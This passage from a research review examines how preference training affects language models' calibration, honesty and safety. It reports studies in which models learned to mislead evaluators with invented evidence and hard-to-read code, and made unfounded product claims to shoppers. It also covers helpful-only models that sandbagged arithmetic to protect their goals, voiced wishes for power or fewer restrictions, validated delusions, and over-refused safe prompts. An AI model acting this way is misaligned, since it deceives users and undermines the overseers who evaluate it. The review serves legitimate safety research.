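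A simple existing remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. With two options, raising $T$ from 1 to 2 turns a split of 90% to 10% into 75% to 25%. Accuracy doesn't change because the options stay in the same order. Xiao and colleagues compared temperature scaling with fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions and their correct answers. They tested both methods on 2,000 other questions from the same collections and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used for training.

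| Model | Same collections: unrepaired | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: unrepaired | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

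Fine-tuning gave the lowest ECE on familiar kinds of question and raised accuracy there by 1 to 4 points. On ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did slightly better than fine-tuning for Vicuna and about equally well for Tülu 3. The fine-tuned models remained competitive in comparisons of chat answers, so better calibration did not require giving up the gains from preference training.

A more intensive version of the fine-tuning also trained the models on the text of the questions. It raised Tülu 3's accuracy on the familiar collections from 62% to 83%, but the model's ECE there was 0.090. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to a threshold beyond which further gains in accuracy worsen calibration. Since accuracy on ARC-Challenge rose by only 2 points, the model may also have learned something specific to the familiar collections.

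Xiao and colleagues call poor calibration after preference training a universal issue, but they chose these four models partly for their poor calibration. They left out Meta's official chat version of Llama 3.1 8B because it was decently calibrated in their tests. Their repair also covers only multiple-choice questions and does not show that a model will express doubt properly in conversation. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) proposes a newer repair for models that post-training has already changed. It trains the model to be both accurate and less overconfident, rather than rescaling the probabilities at the end.

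### What the 2026 studies add

*Forward versus Backward* (2026) compares a model before and after DPO on reasoning problems. When checking its own work, the original model flagged 67.8% of its errors. Two versions trained with DPO on different kinds of reasoning flagged 44.7% and 46.3% of theirs, although they were more accurate overall.

This isolates DPO from the earlier stages of training, but the chosen answers were marked as correct, so the result isn't direct evidence about helpfulness data. It suggests that preference training can make a model worse at detecting its own mistakes even when the labels favor correct answers. DPO may instead have removed the easy errors and left those that are hardest to detect.

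DPO can also be used to improve calibration. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) builds preference pairs that differ only in stated confidence. The chosen response expresses less confidence in false claims and more in true ones. Developers can therefore design pairs that work against any tendency of DPO towards overconfidence.

Developers have had little incentive to do this. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out, so guessing can only raise a model's score.

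An exception is AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge from the independent firm Artificial Analysis. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, it measures the share where the model guessed instead of declining to answer. In the autumn 2026 results, this share varied widely among leading models. The results don't identify the cause, since the models differ in pretraining, preference data and reinforcement learning, and probably also in how their developers trained them to decline questions.

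### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Raters can see when an answer states 90% confidence, but an answer can also persuade them through its evidence and reasoning. Raters who are short of time may reward it for that even if it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with paid evaluators on two tasks.

For the reading task, a version of Llama 2 7B answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The researchers trained it with PPO against two reward models, one fitted to human judgements of such arguments and the other to Chatbot Arena votes. Then 35 experienced readers judged its answers. They could consult the passage and had up to three minutes per question.

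For the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote Python programs. Problems had 34 tests on average, and the reward came from passing the two easiest rather than from preference data. Those two tests imitated the few simple checks that human evaluators tended to run. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases.

| Task and reward | Answers evaluators accepted | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
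|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | up 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | up 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | up 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy hardly changed in any of the three cases. The last column, the false positive rate, covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements and put in about as much effort after the model's training as before. On the programming task they spent slightly longer, 558 seconds compared with 540.

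After training, the model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Their appeal is similar to that of the web links that Llama learned to invent from Dolci. The model's programs also became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's more readable attempt passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first check.

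### The dispute over the reading task

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reading task was close to impossible during training. They report that the program cut each passage to about 482 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer 86 to 88% of the questions. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

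This changes how to interpret the flat accuracy, because if a model cannot find the right answer, training can improve only its argument. With two options per question, the original model's accuracy went from about 52% to 50% with the Arena reward, which is chance level. When Chandna and colleagues repeated that training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then reran the Arena version with Llama 3.1 and step-by-step reasoning, and gave both the model and the reward model the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. To check whether the newer model explained the change, they cut the passages again but kept the other improvements. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows that the missing text mattered a great deal. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have mattered.

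Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They say that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate human raters who have no time to check a long text.

The reply has some merit, since crowdworkers do reward claims they cannot check. But the original paper presented its setup as ordinary RLHF and did not mention the cuts, and a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a text would normally let it read the text. The human results still show that the trained model's wrong answers fooled more people, but they are weak evidence about how often standard training has this effect.

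The critique also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, and they did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody has measured whether the 28% of answers their model still got wrong had become more convincing. They did not retrain the model for the programming task, though they found that the code had cut roughly a third of the problems short and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

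### Claims that ignore what the model knows

An overconfident model and a careless one can make the same false statement. To separate them, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compare what a model claims with what it appears to believe. They borrow the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom bullshit is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Their Bullshit Index is

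$$\text{BI} = 1 - \big|\,r_{pb}(p, y)\,\big|$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives a statement in a multiple-choice question, $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement to the user and 0 if it denies it, and $r_{pb}$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$. If a shopping assistant says that a phone supports 5G only when it gives that a high probability, the index is near 0. If its claims are unrelated to its probabilities, the index is near 1. The index measures indifference to the truth rather than lying. It uses the absolute value of $r_{pb}$, so an assistant that always asserted the opposite of what it believed would also score 0.

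Liang and colleagues simulated a marketplace in which an assistant advises a shopper who wants a particular feature. The shopper can see only prices, while the assistant can also see a list of product features. The researchers varied whether the cheapest product was listed as having the feature, listed as lacking it, or had no entry for it. They compared Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the shopper that the cheapest product had the feature.

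| What the assistant's table showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. When Liang and colleagues asked the trained model multiple-choice questions about the products, its answers suggested that it had mostly stopped reporting the facts, rather than become much more confused about them. This measure of belief relies on token probabilities, which preference training can also distort, so the size of the index's rise is less certain than the finding that the model made false claims.

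After training, more than 80% of the assistant's answers received the top satisfaction rating, far more than before. The training also increased the rate of paltering (using true statements to mislead) by 57.8 percentage points and of claims without evidence by 55.6. In a regression on the value of shoppers' purchases, the loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89.

These effects were much smaller outside the marketplace. On 2,400 scenarios involving 100 other kinds of assistant, the forms of bullshit that Liang and colleagues tracked each rose by about 8 to 10 points. Another language model, o3-mini, labelled the responses, and people who labelled the same kinds of text agreed with one another only slightly better than chance. Counting false claims about product features didn't require such fine judgements, because the researchers knew exactly what the assistant's table contained.

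## Models trained to comply with every request

Nobody asked the assistant in the simulated marketplace to mislead shoppers, but laboratories sometimes remove a model's refusals on purpose. The resulting helpful-only models have side effects of their own.

### Why laboratories make helpful-only models

If a model refuses to help an evaluator with a biological weapon, for example, the evaluator doesn't learn whether it could have helped. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommended that OpenAI report which of gpt-oss's failures on such tests came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. The difference mattered because OpenAI was publishing the model's weights, and anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes tests of versions the company had trained to be as capable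 as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic runs similar tests on models whose weights it keeps private. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that a helpful-only version, with no safeguards, planned and ran simulated influence campaigns well enough to reach the range Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. Outside evaluators also receive models with harmlessness training, models without it, or both.

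A developer can produce such a model by leaving out safety data, as Anthropic did in 2022, or by adding data that rewards compliance. The version of Claude Opus 5.5 that took the influence test may have been made the first way, since the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) describes that version as having "reduced safety training". Leaving out safety data may no longer be enough to prevent refusals. When researchers recently trained several pretrained models as assistants using only harmless maths conversations, the models learned to follow instructions on other topics, but some often refused harmful requests. Recent pretraining text probably contains many examples of AI assistants refusing such requests.

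That experiment comes from *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), a study by researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, a research training programme. It mainly examines the second kind of model, which is trained to comply.

### Five existing models

The researchers first tested five existing helpful-only models. Three were versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The fourth was Jinx, built on the open model Qwen3-32B. The fifth was an "abliterated" version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, meaning someone had edited the network to suppress refusals instead of training it on new answers.

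| Helpful-only model | Emergent misalignment | Refusals of harmful requests | Regret after complying | Support for users' delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinx | Often, sometimes extreme | – | Often | Yes |
| Abliterated Qwen3.5 | Some | – | – | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Some, but much rarer than in Jinx | – | – | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | Often | Often | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | Sometimes | – | Yes |

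A dash means that the researchers did not single out the model for that problem, which is weaker than a clean result.

The two models were misaligned in quite different ways. On a standard set of eight open-ended questions, Jinx's answers included suggestions of dangerous or criminal actions, wishes for world domination, and occasionally references to imagined instructions to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4's answers mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. The researchers consider this wish a natural result of training against refusals, but dangerous in a highly capable model.

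Some models also complied with requests they could still identify as wrong. After giving a harmful answer, Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 often called it inappropriate when the user asked about it. Most of the models kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse, although they could follow other system prompts. A model that did whatever it was told would have refused. The researchers suggest that some helpful-only models may have a broken refusal mechanism.

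Most of the models validated users who expressed delusional beliefs, which is a form of sycophancy. The researchers suspect that training a model not to refuse can also teach it not to question absurd statements.

A model can stop refusing without becoming more honest, so counting only refusals can overstate the success of an edit that removes them. Qwen's developers train it to avoid topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. On questions about those topics, the original Qwen3.5 refused 21% of the time and gave an answer in line with the party's views 72.5% of the time. The abliterated version, which was edited to remove refusals, never refused, but 96.5% of its answers followed the party's views.

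The helpful-only version of Opus 4.5 sandbagged, or deliberately performed below its ability, much more often than the ordinary version. In the test, each model received a goal and then learned that doing well on some simple arithmetic would interfere with it. The helpful-only model explicitly put the goal ahead of accuracy in its written reasoning. The ordinary version often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise, so part of the difference may come from test awareness rather than from values. Either way, an evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to avoid misleading refusals could get misleadingly low scores instead.

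The developers haven't published how they trained these five models, so the comparison can't show why Jinx became so much worse than the Claude models. The cause could be the training data, the training method, or the model each developer started from.

### Compliance data and the benign control

To study the cause directly, the researchers trained their own versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on harmful requests with compliant answers, and added maths problems to preserve general ability.

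The resulting models had many of the same problems. Misalignment generally increased during training. In Haiku it was usually subtle, such as a wish for greater capabilities, and only occasionally led to highly inappropriate answers. The models very often expressed regret after complying, and they were sycophantic and hard to steer back towards refusing. The Qwen models became less censored. All the training data was in English, but the models also complied with harmful requests in Chinese, so they had learned something broader than a response to particular phrases.

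Any further training might have disturbed these models, whatever the data contained. To test this, the researchers repeated the SFT stage with the compliance examples replaced by the same amount of benign data. Harmful compliance stayed low and no egregious misalignment appeared, which indicates that the content of the compliance data caused the damage, rather than further training itself.

The control covered only SFT, so it can't rule out a contribution from reinforcement learning. The word "egregious" doesn't exclude milder changes. The control also compares harmful requests answered helpfully with data that contains neither the requests nor the answers. A second control, with the same harmful requests followed by refusals, would show whether the compliance itself was responsible.

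The wording of the answers also seems to matter. In a smaller experiment, the researchers used the same harmful requests but took the compliant answers from different models, and the amount of emergent misalignment varied with the source. They draw no firm conclusion about why. OLMo 3's sycophancy likewise depended on which models had written its training answers.

OpenAI found that fine-tuning a model to give incorrect answers in any one of many narrow subjects caused emergent misalignment, while fine-tuning it to give correct answers did not. When OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward its o3-mini model for giving incorrect information or writing insecure code, misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version. Removing safeguards may therefore make a model more vulnerable to later training on bad data.

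A model's existing safe character may partly protect it even against compliance training. The MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers often found more emergent misalignment when they applied this training to a pretrained model than to one already trained to be helpful, honest and harmless.

### Training on a written character

The researchers then asked whether a helpful-only model must have these problems. They wrote a constitution describing a model that complies with requests but otherwise behaves well, for example by following a system prompt that tells it to refuse. They trained one group of models on the compliance data and conversations about the constitution, and another group on both of these plus synthetic documents based on the constitution.

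Both groups still complied with nearly all harmful requests, but they showed less emergent misalignment than the models trained on compliance alone. They expressed less regret, followed instructions to refuse more often and, in the Qwen models, gave fewer censored answers. Most of the side effects of compliance training are therefore at least partly avoidable. But the improvement came from specifying the wanted behaviour in some detail. The researchers point out that a general description of helpfulness did not automatically produce behaviours such as obeying a safe system prompt.

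Another test checked whether the constitution had merely hidden the misalignment. The models received harmful requests and then answered questions designed to reveal a desire for power. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on documents but stayed far below the level in other helpful-only models. Informal searches for another trigger found nothing consistent, which is reassuring, although such searches can easily miss a rare trigger.

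Sycophancy was the clearest failure. The models still often supported users' delusions, despite training meant to prevent it. The researchers do not explain why. The two goals may conflict, because the compliance data trains the model to accept what the user wants on thousands of requests, while the constitution requires it to accept the user's instructions but not the user's beliefs, and delusional users often express both in the same sentence.

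The synthetic documents also made sandbagging worse. Models trained on them underperformed on arithmetic more often than ordinary models or the other helpful-only models, and wrote in their reasoning that doing well would hinder their goals. Some did this even when the researchers had given them no goal, and their reasoning included an invented one, such as being deployed or avoiding the removal of some ability. A more coherent character can therefore come with a stronger tendency to protect goals, a serious flaw in a model meant for measuring capabilities.

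Other defects were milder. When a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup and then asked about something unrelated, ordinary models almost always offered sympathy before answering, but many helpful-only models, including the Haiku version trained on documents, just answered. A system prompt asking for compassion partly restored the sympathy. The document-trained Haiku also sometimes described itself as trained to be harmless, so training had not fully instilled its new character. All of the researchers' models behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first.

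### Harmless data that weakened refusals

The benign control seems to contradict a well-known earlier result. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on popular datasets that contained no deliberate harm. These were Alpaca and Dolly, which contain general instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which contains conversations about images. The researchers sent each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5, the most harmful score.

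| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Safety fell in every case, though by far less than after training on openly harmful examples, which raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate to 91.8%. The models complied more often with requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with others, perhaps because the original safety training had covered these categories less well.

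Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes but did not test them. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or training only for usefulness may make it less harmless. Adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%, but with 1,000 examples the rate was still 22.1%, about four times what it was before fine-tuning.

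*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) later obtained a similar result from maths problems alone, and found that the outcome depended on what the model had learned much earlier. The researchers trained some 1.7-billion-parameter models on ordinary web text. For others, they rewrote harmful passages to explain the danger, and added educational texts about ethics and dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests. All the models then went through the same kind of instruction training, which included refusals, and appeared about equally safe.

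After fine-tuning on school maths problems, the models' rates of harmful compliance diverged. The standard model's rate nearly quadrupled, to 38.8%. With the rewritten passages in pretraining, the rate was 33.6%. It fell to 25.1% when pretraining also included the refusals, and to 20.0% with the ethics material. Special tags marking unsafe text lowered it to about 8%. Pretraining on only the safest web text led to a rate of 43.8%, higher than the standard model's. Maini and colleagues think this is because the model had not been exposed to harmful material and so had not learned how to respond to it.

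Testing the models right after safety training would have missed all of this. The models were also small, and a much larger one may keep refusing more reliably.

### What could reconcile the results

Part of the conflict comes from treating refusal and broader misalignment as the same thing. A model can lose some refusals without acquiring the character of Jinx. Qi and colleagues and Maini and colleagues measured whether models complied with harmful requests, and did not report models that expressed a wish for power or gave criminal advice to people who hadn't asked for it.

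*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* provides the better counterexample on misalignment. OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o was already slightly misaligned, and it became up to three times as misaligned after further training on some datasets, including benign answers written by people. The benign control started from models that still had their safety training. Harmless data may therefore amplify existing misalignment but not create it, although OpenAI did not investigate whether this happens in other models.

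The remaining disagreement is about refusals, and differences in the type of benign data probably explain much of it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* compares 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In the main experiments, which used seven of the models, training on Alpaca raised harmful compliance by at least 10 percentage points in all 21 runs. Training on Dolly did so in 18 of 21 runs, and training on a set of coding instructions did so in 15. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly changed the rate by only a few points, except that maths raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B.

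The eighth model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which the helpful-only study also used. It initially complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. That rate rose to 11 to 22% after training on general or coding instructions, but stayed between 0.3 and 2.8% after training on maths or medical questions. If the benign control used data more like the maths or medical questions, we would expect low compliance. Even 22% might look low compared with a model trained to comply with almost everything.

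Other differences could also matter. The helpful-only study's main results come from models that reason before they answer, and the conclusions of the 138-model comparison do not cover such models. Updating all of a model's weights weakened refusals more than training a small added set. Qi and colleagues similarly found more damage with more aggressive settings. Repeating the same training on the same data with a different random seed changed harmful compliance by up to 26 points, so a single benign run that leaves refusals intact is weak evidence that the data is safe.

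At the end of the user's request, probes in the same work distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last position before the answer, the distance between the two kinds of request shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in models whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others. The models still represented whether a request was harmful, but that information had less influence on how they began to answer.

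Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion by copying activations between a model with working refusals and a fine-tuned version of it. The final layer had the most control over whether the model refused. Random benign examples did about as much damage as examples chosen for conflicting with safety training, so removing a few suspicious items from a dataset would not have prevented the damage. A small number of safety examples restored the refusals, which is evidence against forgetting, the first of the two causes that Qi and colleagues proposed.

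Earlier research found that training a model to comply with harmful requests leaves its internal recognition of harm almost unchanged. If this was true of the helpful-only models, Jinx and Sonnet 4.5, their training changed how they began an answer but left most of their information about why the request was wrong. That would make it less surprising that they expressed regret when asked a follow-up question.

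All of these fine-tuning experiments used example answers rather than comparisons. Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found in *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) that preference training can also weaken a model's safeguards, even with only a few harmless pairs that favour help over refusal.

Training on ordinary instructions, with no ratings, can weaken refusals. So when a model refuses less after training on helpfulness data, the raters' judgements may not be the cause. The label-swapping experiments on OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are better evidence of the judgements' effect, because they changed only the judgements.

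## Safe RLHF and other methods that put a limit on harm

One way to reduce the side effects of helpfulness-only data is to label harm separately from helpfulness and limit it during training. The best-known version of this method is *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), developed at Peking University, which trains a chat model to maximize its helpfulness reward while keeping its average harm score below a fixed level.

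### Separate labels for help and harm

The labelling scheme comes from a sibling project, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which took red-teaming questions, mostly from Anthropic, and had Alpaca-7B, an early chat model built on Meta's LLaMA, write several answers to each. A team of about 70 crowdworkers checked the answers against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, theft and self-harm, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

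The larger release contains 361,903 comparisons of each kind. Workers agreed 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 62% on which of two answers was more helpful and 61% on which was less harmful.

BeaverTails labels helpfulness independently of harm, so a detailed recipe for methamphetamine counts as helpful. Its helpfulness labels are helpfulness-only preference data in the strict sense. But the prompts are red-teaming questions, so training on these labels alone comes close to deliberately training a model to comply with harmful requests. The helpfulness half of HH is quite different because it consists mostly of ordinary tasks.

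Dai and colleagues fit a reward model to the helpfulness rankings in the usual way and a cost model, $C(x, y)$, to the harm labels. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w\,C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $s$ is +1 for an answer that workers marked as harmful and −1 for a harmless one. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, which doesn't change if 10 is added to every score. With that term alone, a limit such as "cost below zero" would be meaningless. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing the scores of harmful answers above it and those of harmless answers below it. If a harmful answer scores 2 and a harmless one scores −1, the three terms are about 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31. Adding 10 to both scores would raise the last term to about 9.

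The rankings also matter. GPT-4 judged the model trained with the cost model more harmless than Alpaca in 82.6% of comparisons. This fell to 64.5% when Ji and colleagues replaced the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category, and used the highest probability as the cost.

### Turning the limit into a penalty

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

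$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le 0, \qquad J_R=\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)],\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d$$

The number $d$ sets how strict the limit is, since the average cost may not exceed $-d$. The Lagrangian method, a standard tool for optimizing under a constraint, combines the two parts using a multiplier λ:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\big[-J_R(\pi)+\lambda\,J_C(\pi)\big]$$

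This is the same problem because the outer minimum excludes every model that breaks the limit. For such a model, $J_C$ is positive, so the expression inside the maximum grows without bound as λ increases. For a model within the limit, $J_C$ is zero or negative, so λ = 0 gives the maximum, which is $-J_R$. The outer minimum therefore picks the model with the highest reward among those within the limit.

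In practice, training alternates between the chat model and the multiplier. PPO trains the chat model on $R-\lambda C$, with a KL penalty and with the loss divided by $1+\lambda$ so that updates stay a similar size. The multiplier then changes according to

$$\ln\lambda_{\text{new}}=\ln\lambda+\alpha\,\lambda\,J_C$$

where α is a step size and a moving average of recent costs supplies $J_C$. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and the average cost is 5 above the limit. Then λ rises to 1.22. If the average cost is 5 below the limit, λ falls to 0.82. The penalty grows while the model is too harmful and shrinks once it is safe enough.

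The table shows how λ changes the best response to a harmful request. The last three columns give $R-\lambda C$.

| Answer | Reward | Cost | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Partial, safe help | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Harmful help scores highest when λ is below 2/3, partial help when λ is between 2/3 and 2, and refusal when λ is above 2. Above 2, the model learns to refuse even though the partial answer was already safe, because the refusal's slightly lower cost outweighs a point of helpfulness. The same λ applies to every prompt, so if dangerous requests drive it up, the model can also start refusing harmless ones.

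### The three training rounds of 2023

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts. They trained it in three rounds, each with new answers, labels, reward models and cost models. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model and added the prompts that succeeded. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

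Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human comparisons, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, equivalent to win rates of about 89% and 80%. Alpaca had received SFT but no preference training, so it had much room to improve on both. The same gains would be much harder with a current chat model.

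To test the value of separate labels, the researchers had workers compare the first-round answers by a single overall preference, then trained on those preferences with ordinary PPO. Helpfulness improved, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Workers also agreed less often on the single preference (61.65%) than on helpfulness (69.00%) or safety (66.53%). *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), which introduced a successor to BeaverTails, reports a similar advantage for separate labels on Llama models.

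That comparison changed the training method as well as the labels. A second comparison kept the separate reward and cost models but fixed the weight on cost at one of seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than Safe RLHF as judged by GPT-4. But once Safe RLHF's weight λ settles, it also optimizes $R-\lambda C$ with a constant weight, so training with that weight fixed from the start should in theory lead to the same best model. Safe RLHF's advantage may come from finding a suitable weight or from changing it during training, and testing more closely spaced fixed weights might have narrowed the gap.

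A more recent human evaluation, in *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), was less favourable. Five annotators rated answers to 100 questions from a PKU-SafeRLHF test set. Safe RLHF raised the average safety score from 0.43 to 0.93 but lowered the helpfulness score from 0.87 to 0.50. GPT-4 and the automatic reward model had not rated the starting model as the most helpful. Kim and colleagues explain that their annotators judged helpfulness by different criteria from those in the dataset. Whether Safe RLHF makes a model more helpful therefore depends on what raters count as help when the request is harmful.

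### Building the limit into DPO

Several later methods avoid reinforcement learning by building the limit on harm into DPO. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) still uses reward and cost models, but only to relabel the data. It draws new preferences from the Bradley-Terry model with $r-\lambda c$ as the reward, then runs DPO on them. In the example above, partial help would beat harmful help in 27% of comparisons at λ = 0 and 62% at λ = 1. Another method, SACPO, trains in stages, first for helpfulness and then for safety, according to *BSO* (2026).

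SafeDPO needs neither scoring model. Kim and colleagues return to the original goal of no unsafe answers by giving each one a reward of minus infinity. In the exact solution of the RLHF objective, this makes the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ zero, so the trained model never gives an unsafe answer. In the three-answer example, only partial help and refusal remain. If the starting model gave these equally often and β is 1, partial help makes up 73% of the trained model's answers and refusal 27%.

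To approximate this solution, SafeDPO edits the preference pairs according to their safety labels:

- if the chosen answer is safe, it keeps the pair;
- if the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, it swaps them;
- if both are unsafe, it drops the pair.

SafeDPO also adds a margin to the DPO loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, which strengthens the push away from the unsafe answer. SafeDPO's editing of the pairs resembles the label swaps that restored refusals in OLMo 2, but it uses safety labels instead of a probe to identify the pairs. Kim and colleagues compared the methods on XSTest, using GPT-5.1 as the judge. Refusals in the table include partial refusals.

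| Training method | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered harmlessly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without pairs whose chosen answer is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 4% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Dropping the pairs with unsafe chosen answers helped only a little. Filtering had worked much better for OLMo, probably because SFT had already taught those models to refuse and filtering only had to preserve that behavior. Here the starting model was often unsafe, so training also needed examples of what to avoid.

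SafeDPO gave no harmful answers on this test but refused about one safe prompt in eight. The exact solution removes only unsafe answers, but a real network also applies what it learned to safe prompts with similar wording. The perfect score also depends on the test and the judge, since human annotators gave SafeDPO an average safety score of 0.94.

DPO on the harmlessness labels scored close to Safe RLHF in both columns, so XSTest gives little evidence that balancing the two goals is better than training for safety alone. The difference should appear in how useful the answers are, which these columns do not measure.

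Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured both safety and helpfulness in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. Their starting Llama 3 model answered 46.7% of safety prompts harmlessly. DPO for helpfulness alone lowered this to 30.0%, while the trained model's answers beat the starting model's on helpfulness 68.3% of the time. DPO for safety alone raised the harmless rate to 90.4%, but the trained model beat the starting model on helpfulness only 35.9% of the time. The helpfulness prompts came from HelpSteer2, a general-purpose collection, so the fall in safety looks more like a true side effect than the 14.5% on XSTest does.

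Huang and colleagues also sampled 16 answers to each prompt and built pairs in which the chosen answer was the safe one with the highest reward. Training on these pairs for helpfulness and safety at once gave a harmless rate of 99.5% and a helpfulness win rate of 54.4%. Training for one goal after the other gave about the same harmless rate but a win rate of only 39.6%. Safety training in stages can therefore undo gains in helpfulness even when the safe answers are chosen for their quality.

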